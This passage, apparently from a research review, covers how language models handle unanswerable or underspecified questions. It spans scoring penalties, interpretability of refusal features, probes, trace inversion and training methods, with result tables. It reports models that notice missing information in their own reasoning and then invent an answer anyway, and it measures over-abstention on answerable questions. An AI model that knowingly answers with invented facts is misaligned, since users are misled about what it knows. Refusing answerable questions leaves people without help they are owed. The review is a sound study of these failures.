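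The objection is correct about what a penalty does to a finished model, but training with one could improve discrimination, the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Without a penalty, discrimination doesn't raise the best possible score, because a model gets that score by answering everything. With a three-point penalty, the best possible score is 0 for a model with no discrimination, 12 for this one, and 70 for one with perfect discrimination. Training would therefore reward better discrimination, although the penalty can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

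Stating the target in the prompt also makes models easier to compare. A good model can adjust to the target, and researchers can check whether its accuracy and error rates change as they should. When the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model or a bold one looks better may depend on the scoring.

The results in Horokh and Rizzo's notes are encouraging but don't answer the objection. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All four abstained more often when told that abstaining would earn partial credit, but a higher threshold for answering could produce that change by itself.

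The lecture also covered a simple remedy, which is to ask the model twice and give the answer only if both attempts agree. This reduced hallucinations, but accuracy fell too, so the check also withheld some correct answers. Models with the check scored higher than those without it when the prompt stated the partial credit, and lower when it didn't.

### When a name seems familiar

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mechanism that sometimes makes a model answer when it lacks the fact it needs. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, by looking for features, which are patterns in its activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced how the features affected one another, then strengthened or weakened some to see whether the replies changed.

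One group of features is active when the assistant declines to answer because it lacks information, or when it questions a premise. These "can't answer" features seem to be on by default whenever a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them, which lets the model answer.

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines because nothing suppresses its default of declining. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppresses that default, and the model answers "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues could partly reverse both results. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

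The mechanism fails when the model has learned a name but not the fact requested. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. Weakening them enough made the model decline to answer. Those features stayed off for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and the model replied that it couldn't name a paper.

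In this case, the model's signal tracks familiarity with a person, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about them. This may be why the false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied were more common for popular subjects. If the same mechanism operates on ambiguous questions, a familiar title such as *Casino Royale* would also suppress the default of declining to answer, although recognizing the title doesn't help the model decide which film the user means.

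The finding also complicates the argument about grading. When the researchers gave the same model an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport to continue, it wrote "Pickleball", as Kalai and colleagues' theory of base models would predict. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the model's tendency to decline questions to post-training, so that training reduced at least some guessing in this model.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) had earlier found directions in models' activations that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or film. The circuit is probably only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their natural strength to get clear effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the Jordan question. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

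### Reasoning that identifies the problem

The low-threshold explanation predicts that a model will show signs of recognizing a flawed question even when it answers. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues looked for such signs in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems with deliberate defects, such as one that uses an undefined operation ⊗. They prompted the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable.

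When the models failed, they either invented the missing information and solved the problem, or kept reasoning until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens, often going back over the same gap. For the three models with a published breakdown on the main test set, about two thirds of the failures ran to the limit. In those cases the model wasted time and gave the user no answer, but it did not commit to a false one.

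To test whether the models had detected the defect, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the attempts that never finished, the model correctly abstained at least once. The share was smaller for attempts that ended in an invented answer. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, although that request reveals that something is wrong.

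The researchers also trained probes on activations from the reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. By then the model may have written that information is missing, so the probes could be detecting those words. That matters little for explaining failures to abstain, because the final reply didn't reflect the signal, whether it was in the activations or in plain text.

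In failed attempts, models also answered "I don't know" less often when interrupted, and with lower confidence, than in successful ones. This fits a signal that is present but too weak to cross the threshold.

Liu and colleagues then used the probes while the model was reasoning. When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, they inserted a warning not to guess and prompted the model to finish early.

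| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before → after | Correct on answerable problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Correct abstention rose by 37 points on average, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only 1.4 points. A model with no information about which problems were answerable could not have abstained so selectively. But the drop in accuracy may undercount unnecessary abstentions, because accuracy doesn't change when a model abstains on an answerable problem it would have gotten wrong.

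### Answers to a different question

Gourabathina and colleagues propose that a model forms its own version of the user's question and answers that instead. If the payphone problem doesn't give a rate, the model answers a version that does. If the question contains a false premise, the model may treat the premise as true or change it. For a question of taste, it may report what most people think.

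They turned this idea into a test called trace inversion. The model writes out its reasoning, then a second prompt gives it only that reasoning and asks it to reconstruct the question. Three automatic checks compare the reconstruction with the original question, and the system abstains if they vote that the two don't match. For the payphone problem, the reconstruction would probably include an opening rate that the user never gave.

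On nine datasets, four models using this method correctly decided whether to answer 70% to 76% of the time. The best competing method for each model scored 52% to 65%. Abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly counts as a mistake, so extra caution alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The method also did nearly as well on datasets that included unanswerable questions as on those without them, while the other methods did much worse.

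These results show that comparing questions is a good way to detect failures, but they don't show that the model misread anything. The reconstruction would contain an invented rate whether the model overlooked the gap or noticed it and assumed a value. Li and Gu's results suggest that models commonly notice a problem and answer anyway. Qwen3-4B failed on about 53 of every 100 unanswerable questions, and in roughly 34 of those 53, it had explicitly identified the problem in its reasoning before answering. Misreading could explain some of the other 19, but so could a missing signal or reasoning that never finished.

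The account also fits some errors better than others. It fits poorly when a model gives the wrong birthday for the right person, because the model hasn't answered a different question in any useful sense.

### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Training a model to stop reasoning sooner should help if long reasoning leads it to answer despite a problem that has already come up in that reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested this on four reasoning models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Before that test, they compared models with people. The 83 people whose results they analysed spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more when they should have abstained. The missing information usually came up within the first quarter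 of the models' reasoning.

The reward for each attempt was

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It earns 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it continues to 40.

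Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this reward with one for correctness alone and one for correctness with a penalty on total length. A correct abstention counted as a right reply under all three.

| Training reward | Average reasoning on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 tokens | n/a |
| Correctness only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
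| Correctness and total length | 243 tokens | −9 points |
| Correctness and stopping after noticing a gap | 591 tokens | −3 points |

The new reward raised abstention recall by an average of 17.5 points according to the results section, or by 14.7% according to the abstract. But all three rewards improved abstention, including the one that barely shortened the reasoning, so much of the gain probably came from rewarding correct abstention. Long reasoning may be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that the share of invented answers rose when they made models finish early without the warning against guessing.

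The three-point fall in accuracy on answerable questions could come from unnecessary abstentions, wrong answers or both, so it isn't clear whether over-abstention rose. The result therefore doesn't show that the models got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, which could have made the models more cautious in general. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmarks, so the models may have learned what unanswerable questions in those benchmarks look like.

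### Training on a single example

Li and Gu's remedy is a stricter test of the low-threshold explanation, because it gives the model almost nothing new to learn. They trained Qwen3 models on the payphone problem alone:

1. The model writes 32 attempts at the problem without special instructions.
2. A frozen copy of the same model gets the problem with two extra sentences, which tell it to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't. The copy then computes next-token probabilities at every point in the 32 attempts.
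3. Training moves the model's probabilities closer to the copy's.
4. The process repeats until the model has had ten updates.

At each token position, training reduces the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the copy's. Training never gives the model a correct answer or a label marking the problem as unanswerable.

Li and Gu then tested the models without the extra sentences on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions in mathematics, history and science.

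| Model and method | Correctly abstained | Over-abstained | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, two-sentence prompt | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on 1,120 examples | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on one example | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 47.8% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, two-sentence prompt | 78.7% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
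| Qwen3-8B, trained on 1,120 examples | 79.0% | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on one example | 85.9% | 2.6% | 89.1% |

Training Qwen3-4B on one example added about 158 correct abstentions and 11 unnecessary ones. Most users would accept that tradeoff, but it doesn't show that the model got better at telling when to abstain.

The four Qwen3-4B results look like points on a single curve. Correct abstention increases with each row, and each gain comes with a larger increase in over-abstention than the last. Raising a threshold on an unchanged signal would produce the same pattern. Probe results support this interpretation. Probes trained on the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions in a separate set with an average AUROC of 0.957 on that model and 0.955 on the model after training.

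Training mainly changed how the model used what it had already written. Beforehand, it gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of the cases where its reasoning had identified the defect. This fell to 15.2% after two updates and 4.5% after ten.

The missing rate also seems essential to the effect. When Li and Gu restored the sentence giving the rate and trained on the solvable version, correct abstention stayed at 45.8%. Training instead on a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised it to 76.2% with only 0.6% over-abstention. Other examples led to over-abstention of up to 6.8%, so the choice of example affects the threshold for abstaining.

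Training raised correct abstention in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 53.5% to 64.1% without the usual increase in over-abstention, which stayed at 0.3%. But the two-sentence prompt alone had raised correct abstention to 69.6%, with 0.6% over-abstention. The original model could therefore already distinguish questions it should answer from those it should decline at least as well as the trained model did.

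Longer training on the one example gradually makes the larger models decline more of the answerable hard science questions. Li and Gu suggest that a gap in the model's knowledge can look like a gap in the question. The method also depends on the prompted copy detecting a problem. If the model has learned a false fact and neither its activations nor the copy's reply shows any doubt, the training has nothing to transfer.
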